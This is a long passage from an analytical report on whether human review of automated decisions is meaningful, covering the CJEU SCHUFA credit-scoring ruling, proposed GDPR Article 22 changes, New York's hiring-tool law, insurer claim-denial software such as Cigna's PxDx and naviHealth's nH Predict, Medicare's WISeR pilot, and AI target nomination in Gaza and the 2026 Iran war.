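Treating the score as the decision also changes what "solely" refers to. When the decision was the bank's refusal, a bank employee who looked at the application could take the whole process outside Article 22. Once the score is the decision, the employee comes after it, and her involvement cannot make the calculation any less automated. It matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score. Without any change to the text of Article 22, the court closed one way in which real authority had been passing from the human who formally held it. The ruling is a counterexample to the idea that loosely worded rules can only become narrower with time.

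The CJEU's wider reading of "decision" still allows credit scoring, but a score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis for an exception, a German provision on scoring. It had serious doubts about that provision, partly because it regulates the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU left the question to the German court, adding that SCHUFA would be breaching the ban if the provision did not qualify. A national law that does authorise scoring must provide safeguards that include at least the right to human intervention and the right to challenge the result.

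The judges did not set a threshold for "strongly", and a lender's overall figures may not show whether a score meets it. A bank might have 1,000 applicants, 200 of them with low scores, and refuse 196 of those 200 along with 160 of the other 800 for unrelated reasons. Only 55% of its 356 refusals would go to people with low scores, so a manager could describe the score as one factor among several. Yet the bank would have refused 98% of the applicants with low scores. The Wiesbaden court's finding was also about what happens to people with low scores, so it fits the worry about selective automation better than an average would.

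Even 98% does not quite prove that the bank relied on the scores. People with low scores may also have low incomes or large debts, and the bank might have refused most of them without seeing a score. An auditor could test this by altering the scores on closed files and checking whether the decisions change. The CJEU did not need such a test because it took the facts from the German court, but a lender that disputes the facts in a future case could raise the point.

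In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the judgment but identifies a practical problem. Whether a score counts as a decision seems to depend on how the buyer uses it. The same score would be a decision if one bank refused everyone below a threshold, but only information if another bank weighed it with other evidence. Yet the credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, as Binns and Veale had pointed out, and it may not yet know whether a bank, an employer or an insurer will buy the score, or how the buyer will use it.

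Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American law that requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers, and the key factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. His approach would be simpler to apply and would remove the temptation for an agency to learn as little as possible about its customers' practices. But it would also impose the full conditions of Article 22 on scores that hardly influence anyone, a problem the American law avoids by requiring only disclosure.

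It is also uncertain how far the reasoning extends beyond cases with three parties, because the CJEU tied the risk of circumvention to that arrangement. The argument about missing information is weaker when a bank calculates its own scores, since the bank knows how it does so and can explain them to the customer. The broad definition of "decision" still seems to cover an in-house score that leads to refusal almost every time. If courts rejected that extension, lenders would have a reason to bring scoring in-house and rely on an employee's confirmation, and courts would again have to decide what makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful.

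### Rewriting Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, reproduces the proposed wording in its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft of 20 February. The amendment would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under the three existing exceptions. This changes less than it seems to, because the CJEU already reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions.

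The more important change would let a company automate a decision necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under the Working Party's guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive alternative exists, so a lender whose staff could assess applications would struggle to rely on the contract exception. Under the Commission's wording, the lender could qualify even if it had capable loan officers and chose not to use them.

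The proposal left the word "decision" unchanged, so a credit score on which a bank draws strongly would still have counted as one. It replaced only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, so customers would have kept their right to human intervention afterwards. More lending decisions would no longer have required a human to help make them, though a human might have had to reconsider them if the customer objected. Many people who are refused automatically will not object, particularly if they assume that nothing can be done.

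Because the Commission had to publish its wording, opponents could campaign against it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, analysed the governments' first compromise draft in March. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the change to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped, along with a proposed new definition of personal data. A separate EDRi article, *The Digital Omnibus*, described the proposal to weaken Article 22 as "no longer present" and credited policymakers with listening to civil society, academics and data protection authorities. EDRi is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but it had little reason to overstate how much governments had conceded.

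Negotiations continued after the February draft. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, records five successive compromise texts and amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR. Governments agreed their final position on 21 October. SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, summarised the changes it would make to the GDPR, including a longer deadline for reporting data breaches and simpler duties to inform people in low-risk situations. Neither that summary nor the list of GDPR changes in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, mentions automated decisions.

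This is consistent with governments having kept Article 22 as it is, but its absence from a summary is weak evidence. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an official summary of the Commission's original proposal, does not mention Article 22 either, although that proposal rewrote two of the article's paragraphs. The summary describes the amendments as technical. An open change can therefore also go unnoticed when it is one of very many, and only the wording of the October mandate can confirm that the article is unchanged.

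Parliament had not adopted its own position by late October, so talks on the final law could not begin. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* cites noyb, an Austrian privacy group that opposes the package, as saying that most members of the centre-right European People's Party tended to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members wanted to keep the existing ones and far-right groups increasingly opposed the proposals. Parliament could in principle restore the Commission's wording.

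Another definition in the package could affect Article 22 indirectly, because the article belongs to a law that covers only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. Lewis Silkin describes a new provision, Article 25a, under which data stripped of direct identifiers may be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. According to noyb, such data would regularly fall outside the GDPR. A credit refusal would be unaffected, because a bank always knows who its loan applicant is. But a website that treats visitors differently according to a profile attached to a tracking number might be able to argue that it uses no personal data and that Article 22 therefore does not apply.

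Britain openly changed the rule itself. It had kept the GDPR's wording after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment on the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. The general restriction remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

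The British act also tightened the law by defining a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". This put into statute a principle from European regulators' guidelines, that a token reviewer does not count. But ministers can specify by regulation which cases do or do not have meaningful involvement. Regulations normally receive much less debate than an act, so a later narrowing of the definition could attract far less attention than the original reform did.

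### New York's conditions on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, does not require a human to choose whom to hire. Employers may use an automated tool if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and if they publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law shares a difficulty with Article 22, because employers have these duties only if the software contributes enough to the decision.

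New York's law covers tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. It defines an employment decision broadly, as screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion, so an employer cannot argue that only the final job offer counts. The law therefore clearly covers early sorting, the stage where Binns and Veale found Article 22 hard to apply.

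The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then issued a rule defining the phrase. Under the rule, software substantially assists or replaces human discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. In ordinary English, a score can substantially assist an employer who does none of these things.

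The weighting test produces odd boundaries. The table shows how it applies to an employer that combines a software score with an interview and a candidate's work history and never lets the score overrule a conclusion reached another way.

| Software score | Interview | Work history | Weight alone brings the tool under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| 34% | 33% | 33% | Yes |
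| 33% | 33% | 34% | No |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | No, because the two weights are equal |

An employer could therefore give software half the weight in its choices and owe no audit, while another that gave it 34% would owe one. A criterion's formal weight can also differ from its real influence. If every candidate who reaches the interview does well there, the interview hardly separates them, and a score with a smaller weight may settle who gets the job. Many employers set no weights. Their recruiters see a ranking and use their judgment, as participants did in the hiring experiment where biased recommendations heavily shifted people's choices. These employers can claim in good faith that the software is one consideration among many.

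The CJEU's test avoids some of this because "draws strongly" concerns what happens to people with low scores, not the weights a company has written down. But it is vaguer and can be harder to apply. An employer can check its own procedures against the New York weighting test in an afternoon, whereas a German credit agency may need to investigate its customers' lending records. Regulators who want firms to comply without litigation have a fair reason to prefer the New York test, though firms can design around it more easily.

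The city's narrowing of the law is hard to classify as either erosion or open change. The agency acted publicly, publishing drafts, holding hearings and receiving comments. But the council's phrase remains in the statute, and someone who reads only the statute would expect it to cover many more tools than it does.

Few employers appear to have complied visibly. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators search employers' websites as a job applicant would, looking for the audits and notices that the law requires. Only a small fraction of the employers had posted an audit. The law's narrow definition probably contributed, but the study cannot establish this because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them and need not tell anyone the answer. A missing audit could mean, for example, that the law does not cover the employer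 or that the employer is not complying.

Some employers may use no such software for jobs in the city. Others may use it but have correctly concluded from reading the rule that it doesn't cover their tool. Some may be covered but ignore the law because they expect no penalty, and some may never have heard of it. Others may have commissioned an audit and then decided not to publish figures that a rejected candidate could cite in a discrimination lawsuit. None of these employers would have audit results on its website, so outsiders cannot tell them apart.

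A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office provides independent evidence that weak enforcement by the city was part of the cause. The city's enforcement agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Candidates can hardly complain about a tool if nobody has told them that an employer is using it, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. When the auditors checked companies that the agency had already reviewed, they identified many more potential violations than the agency had.

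That finding suggests the definition alone doesn't explain the absence of audits, since a potential violation exists only where the law appears to apply. But it doesn't show how much the definition contributes. Measuring that would require knowing which employers use hiring software, how their recruiters use the results, and how many tools the statute's phrase would cover but the agency's rule would not. The city could collect this information by requiring every employer that uses such software to register it, whatever weight the score carries, and to give a reason if it considers itself exempt. Inspectors could then check the claimed exemptions instead of trying to infer why audits are missing.

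## Health insurance denials that a clinician must sign

American health insurers can use software to refuse claims for clerical reasons, such as a wrong billing code. Refusing a claim because the treatment was not medically necessary takes a judgment about the patient, and laws or regulations in many states require one of the insurer's doctors to review the claim first. Regulators expect these doctors, known as medical directors, to examine the patient's records, consult the insurer's coverage policy and apply their own expertise. Because these rules require a doctor, whereas Europe's Article 22 requires only a human, an inspector can easily confirm that a qualified person signed, but it is much harder to find out how much that person decided.

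Two systems have led to lawsuits in the United States. In one, doctors signed denials far faster than anyone could read a file. In the other, an insurer's staff reportedly had to keep patients' nursing-home stays close to the length software predicted.

### Cigna's PxDx system

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records of Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") uses a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If the treatment on a claim doesn't match the diagnosis, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director to sign. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that submitting 50 took ten seconds.

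A team led by Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, built PxDx more than a decade ago. The reporters describe it as closer to a lookup table than to modern AI. A doctor's review can become a formality even when the software is this simple.

According to the records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, or two and a half weeks of work for one doctor. A single medical director signed 121,000 of the refusals, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. At five minutes per claim, the 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

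The system saved money because the review cost almost nothing. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse screens before a medical director reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many small claims were worth less than that, so Cigna paid them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a proper review had cost even $200, reviewing them all would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna would have saved. The duty to have a doctor review each refusal had therefore protected these patients, probably unintentionally, by making small refusals too expensive. PxDx removed that expense, so the protection ended even though the duty stayed in force.

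Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal, so even if every appeal succeeded it would keep about 95% of the savings. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his physician had suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had cited the records, so a fuller review evidently doesn't guarantee a sensible answer.

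Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx lets its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient goes without care because it reviews these claims after treatment. A former executive found the explanation about faster payment odd, since Cigna had already been paying the claims. The reporters could not establish how many claims the software approves, which would help show whether Cigna created it for that purpose.

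Muney offered a stronger defence: the list picked out claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and making doctors open every file would only add to the cost of medicine. If a test never suits a diagnosis, a doctor who reads the file will reach the same answer more slowly. But then whoever wrote the list made the medical judgment before the patient fell ill, and state rules require a judgment on the individual case. Maryland's insurance regulator said that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with the state's law.

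No court has yet decided whether PxDx is lawful. Cigna members sued in California in July 2023, and Cigna's *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) argued, among other things, that two of them could not sue because PxDx had not refused their claims. Judge Dale Drozd later rejected part of the case but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, according to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In August 2026, lawyers for the two sides told the court in a *Joint Stipulation* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

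### nH Predict and the 1% target

The other system affects patients while they are still receiving care. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, lets people choose a private plan, known as Medicare Advantage, instead of the traditional public one. After a three-day hospital stay, traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home. Private plans often stop paying much sooner, and many have hired the company naviHealth to manage nursing home stays. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

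naviHealth's nH Predict software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will need to stay and sets a target date for discharge. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated it in 2023, in articles reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. One of their cases was Dolores Millam, who entered a Wisconsin nursing home with a broken leg in August 2020. Her doctor had ordered her to keep off the leg for at least six weeks, but the software predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, when staff still had to move her with a hoist. She lost two appeals and ran up a bill of almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason to stop.

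A prediction ends a stay only when someone acts on it. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) reports that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed the margin to 1%. The company's doctors deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed longer. The STAT reporters' awards entry, *Denied by AI* (Online Journalism Awards), adds that staff risked being fired if they strayed from the predictions.

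Such margins leave little room. Suppose a case manager has 100 patients, each with a predicted stay of 15 days, or 1,500 days in all. If the target applies to the total, a 3% margin allows 45 extra days and a 1% margin allows 15. One patient who needs 30 days uses up the 1% margin. If a second patient also needs longer, the manager must send someone else home early or miss the target.

Automation bias may explain some of the deference, but a target like this constrains even people who distrust the software. It also makes the override rate nearly useless as evidence of the predictions' quality, because managers have decided in advance how much disagreement they will tolerate.

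The company told STAT that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" but serves as a guide for families and care providers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a naviHealth spokesperson describing the predicted lengths as "estimates only". The reply could be true if a doctor made every determination, but like SCHUFA's defence of its credit scores, it depends on counting only the last step as the decision. Needlessly long stays were a real problem. Nursing homes had for decades made money from them, and many experts think such patients often do better at home. But naviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performed in practice, so when a stay outlasted the prediction, outsiders could not tell whether the stay was too long or the prediction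 was wrong.

### What the appeal figures show

Patients rarely appeal these denials. The complaint against UnitedHealth puts the share of policyholders who do at 0.2%, according to The Hospitalist. Patients who appeal often win. A federal inspector general found that UnitedHealthcare had reversed 99.7% of the denials of skilled nursing facility admission that patients or their doctors appealed. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), one from each party, wrote to the insurer about these new findings in July 2026.

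That figure covers patients seeking admission to a nursing facility, while nH Predict gives a target date for leaving one, so the figure is not an error rate for the software. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, and some may send in records that the first reviewer didn't have. Still, an insurer that reverses its denials on appeal almost every time cannot have had much confidence in its first decisions, which the company says were all made by human reviewers.

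Some evidence suggests that naviHealth caused more refusals. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate subcommittee's majority staff, found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent bought naviHealth. The inspector general found that naviHealth refused admission to people already living in nursing homes nearly 50% more often than other Medicare Advantage insurers did. But UnitedHealthcare also refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers, and it told a court under oath that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals. An insurer can refuse a lot of care without nH Predict, so the wish to save money probably explains part of the rise in nursing refusals too.

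### A promise in the insurance contract

The lawsuit over nH Predict, which patients' families and others filed in November 2023, now depends on what UnitedHealthcare promised its members. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Judge John Tunheim found that federal law overrode several of the state-law claims. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

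UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of evidence-gathering to cover only whether it had used nH Predict "in place of" its medical directors in the named plaintiffs' cases. That question could have missed the staff targets altogether, because a doctor who signs whatever the software suggests has not obviously been replaced. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to produce documents on whether it designed the tool to supplant physicians' decisions, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined medical directors and care coordinators. UnitedHealth does not have to produce its source code, but the pay and discipline records bear more directly on who held real authority.

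The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class status and lists December 2027 as the expected trial-ready date. In August the two sides were still arguing over the company's late defence that courts may not revisit insurance prices filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the company could have raised this defence years earlier.

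### Signature, information, time and freedom

To make a decision, a reviewer needs a licence, the relevant facts, enough time to consider them and the freedom to disagree with the software without risking her job. New rules in the United States mostly address the licence and the facts.

Since 2024 a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the patient's own history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, says insurers may use software to predict how long a stay will last but may not end it based on the prediction alone. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions on medical necessity for licensed professionals, who must consider similar information. The Washington State Legislature adopted much the same standard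 in *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which passed without an opposing vote and took effect in June.

| Rule | Who must decide | Facts the reviewer must consider | Minimum time per case | Ban on staff targets tied to software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Medicare Advantage rule | A physician or other suitable professional | The patient's history, doctor's advice and clinical notes | None | None |
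| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or competent professional | The patient's history, doctor's advice and circumstances | None | None |
| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or health professional | The patient's history, doctor's advice and circumstances | None | None |

Requiring doctors to consider the patient's own facts is an improvement on requiring only a signature. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds clearly breaks this duty, and so does an insurer that ends a stay only because a predicted date has arrived. An insurer that sends a doctor the full file but allows 90 seconds to read it may comply on paper. An insurer that rewards its staff for matching the prediction may also comply on paper, as long as each refusal cites something in the patient's notes.

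Washington sets a maximum time for reviews rather than a minimum. Insurers must answer electronic requests within three days, or one day if the case is urgent. This helps patients waiting for treatment, but an insurer that doesn't hire more reviewers can meet the deadline only by giving each case less attention. Reviewers could easily get around a minimum time per file by leaving the file open while doing something else. A ban on tying pay or discipline to agreement with software would be harder to evade, and investigators could check compliance against personnel records. Utah comes closest to such a ban. According to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*, from January 2027 its insurers must base refusals on a reviewer's "independent medical judgment", a requirement that a 1% target would seem to violate.

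The Washington act also has gaps relevant to the two systems described here. Its standards apply to prior authorisation, the approval an insurer gives before treatment, whereas PxDx reviews claims afterwards. It defines AI as machine learning, which would probably exclude a fixed list like Cigna's, although a separate sentence forbids any algorithm from refusing care without human review. It bars AI only from being the "sole means" of refusing care, which is open to the same argument as "solely" in Article 22.

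The act's most useful provision may be a reporting duty. Starting in October 2026, large insurers must tell the state each year what percentage of their refusals AI "aided", and which procedures they most often refused and then approved on appeal. The act doesn't define "aided", so one insurer might count every file that software summarised while another counted only those with a recommendation to refuse. It also doesn't expressly require the state to publish the AI percentage. The two senators asked UnitedHealthcare for more revealing information, including how many of its reviewers are doctors and what policies stop predictive software from unduly influencing them.

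### WISeR and payment by savings

Traditional Medicare has long required prior approval for few treatments, but CMS is now testing a model that combines such approval with AI. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 17 kinds of services that CMS has linked to overuse, waste or fraud, including skin substitutes and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees (Homchick and Forsyth, 2025, *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Overuse of Medicare Services*). It excludes emergency care and anything that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

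Six technology companies run the reviews and must employ clinicians to validate the results. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CMMI Model to Test Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (2025), CMS says licensed clinicians will determine every recommendation not to pay. In the terms used above, WISeR regulates the signature and, by requiring published evidence-based criteria, some of the information. However, the clinicians work for the companies, and Mondaq's *WISeR Model Will Test the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Prior Authorization* explains that CMS pays those companies a percentage of the savings from their reviews.

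Suppose that a company receives 10% of the savings from refusals and that a procedure costs $5,000. A refusal that stands earns the company $500, and an approval earns nothing. If a clinician spends half an hour reviewing the file, the company pays $100 for the review and loses the $500 if the clinician turns the refusal into an approval. CMS has said that it will adjust the companies' payments based on measures such as the speed of decisions and the experience of patients and doctors. This could offset some of the incentive to refuse, though a fast decision isn't necessarily a careful one. Medicare Advantage insurers face a similar incentive, since they keep what they don't spend on care.

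The law firm Morgan Lewis warned in *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (July 2025) that CMS had not committed to auditing the tools or setting standards for their accuracy and fairness. The WISeR pilot is still in its first year, so there are no full-year figures on how many denials clinicians overturned before they were issued, or how many patients later won on appeal. CMS plans to end the pilot on 31 December 2031, although pilots can run past their planned end. House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal it before it started.

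## Military targets proposed by AI and approved by officers

Unlike a refusal that a doctor signed too quickly, an air strike cannot be appealed, so armed forces do most of their checking before an attack. AI now produces much of the information that officers check.

Soldiers often describe an attack as a chain of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, lists Israel's Gospel system and the Pentagon's Project Maven among the programs meant to speed up this chain. Such a system typically gathers satellite images, intercepted calls and phone locations, then compares each person or building with the pattern of known targets. It scores or ranks each one, proposes those near the top as targets, and may suggest a weapon. An officer then approves or rejects the proposal.

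In the last publicly available edition of the American targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) put the commander's decision in the fourth of six phases, after the staff have drawn up the targets and worked out which weapons suit them. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, for both jobs in 2026.

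Policies on autonomous weapons mostly apply after a target has been proposed. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can select and engage targets without direct human authorisation. Software that recommends a building to an officer doesn't meet this definition, because it releases no weapon and the officer authorises the strike. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive applies to the weapon that flies to the coordinates, but it can leave out the program that proposed them.

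There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there, because if every tool that informed an attack counted as a weapon, even a weather forecast or a spreadsheet would need a weapons review. The general laws of war still bind whoever uses the software, including the duty to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Broader commitments on military AI are weak. More than 50 countries had signed an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI by April 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*), but it is not binding and Israel had not signed it.

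### How a shortlist shapes a decision

Political scientists have a theory of what happens when one party proposes and another approves. In the best-known version, published by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal in 1978, a public agency proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that both sides know in advance.

Suppose the typical voter wants a budget of 100, dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and knows the budget will be 60 if the vote fails. A budget of 139 is 39 away from what she wants, while the fallback is 40 away, so she votes yes. An agency that wants as much money as possible will propose just under 140. If the fallback were 30, it could get almost 170. The voter has the final say and nobody deceives her, but the outcome is far from her first choice, and a worse fallback can push it further away. The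 agency's advantage disappears if voters can amend the proposal, since they would change the figure to 100.

An officer reviewing a proposed target is in a similar position. If she rejects it, there is no strike, which counts against her if her superiors are demanding more targets. She can amend the proposal only if she has the time and access to search the underlying data herself. The two cases differ in that the software has no wish for a bigger budget or a longer list. But someone chose what the software should look for and how high a score makes a person a target, and an officer who sees only the result may not know what they chose.

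Counting how many times the options are halved gives a rough idea of how much a shortlist narrows a choice. If an AI system cuts 1,000 possible targets to four and an officer picks one, the system has halved the options about eight times and the officer twice. The system therefore did roughly 80% of the narrowing, although the officer made the decision.

This measure has serious limits. It treats all the options as equally plausible, but if 900 of the 1,000 were empty fields that no officer would consider, the real choice was among 100 and the software's share falls to about 70%. It also ignores who wrote the criteria. A commander who told the system to list only missile launchers within 200 kilometres did some of the narrowing herself. She might have picked the same target from the full list, in which case the shortlist only saved her time. The measure leaves out what is at stake, since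 the last halving could be a choice between an arms depot and a school. An auditor could test whether a shortlist affects decisions by altering it, as with a machine's advice on closed files, and seeing how often the officers' choices change.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Most of what the public knows about how AI nominates targets in war comes from Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the Gospel as an algorithm that processes surveillance data to list buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", uses phone tracking to alert operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

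The Israeli military has spoken openly about the Gospel, its AI system for finding targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claims that the system helped it find fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, an average of over 300 a day since the war began, and the military said it had used AI to select many of them. The Conversation repeats a former intelligence officer's description of the system as "a mass assassination factory".

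In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published the fullest account of Lavender in +972 and Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to identify militants during the war. According to Meyer, the developers trained Lavender on photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched those members. At one point, its list of potential targets reportedly reached 37,000 people.

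Human Rights Watch thinks the tool uses positive unlabelled learning. The algorithm receives some examples that people have labelled as militants and a much larger unlabelled group, which it searches for people who resemble the examples. Officers reportedly choose the score above which a person becomes a target. If they lower it, more people are added to the list even though nobody has learnt anything new about them.

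Before the war in Gaza, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Officers said that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army gave sweeping approval to adopt the target lists of Lavender, an AI system. An extract from Abraham's article in Longreads (2024) reports that officers were not required to examine the raw intelligence and typically spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was male. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* quotes one officer as saying that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

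Too many cases for too few reviewers cannot fully explain the short checks. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. One officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, and even 50 a day would take him only 17 minutes. The officers gave two other reasons, that superiors shouted at them for more targets and that most people on the list seemed too junior to be worth an analyst's time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, adds automation bias and fatigue as likely causes.

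According to Ynet, the army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a random sample and concluding that the software was 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong to an armed group. Confirming that a target was male would have exposed very few of these mistakes, because a wrongly marked civilian man would pass the check.

The error rate could have been higher than the sample suggested, partly because the training data reportedly included some civil defence workers. Yossi Sariel, who led the Israeli signals intelligence unit, described a very similar "target machine" in a 2021 book and listed frequent changes of phone or address as grounds for suspicion, although people fleeing bombing also change both often.

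In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

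Part of the denial is hard to accept. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at the signals intelligence unit described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The claims about directives are harder to assess because the officers were describing practice, and an army can require independent verification while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name.

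The evidence for the officers' account also has gaps. The account reached the public through one journalist, and Meyer could not verify it. Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Outsiders don't have the system's logs, which would show how long each approval took and how many names the reviewers rejected.

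If the account is right, Lavender was closer to Romer and Rosenthal's model than to a shortlist of four, because an officer saw one name at a time and could only accept or reject it. Narrowing Gaza's roughly two million residents to 37,000 names takes nearly six halvings. A reviewer who rejects half of those names adds one more halving, and a reviewer who rejects one in ten adds about 0.15 of a halving. Human influence lay mainly with the commanders who set the threshold, dropped the earlier checks and, according to the officers, allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians.

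### Maven and the Minab school

The United States used AI for targeting on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a proposed target list, but Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

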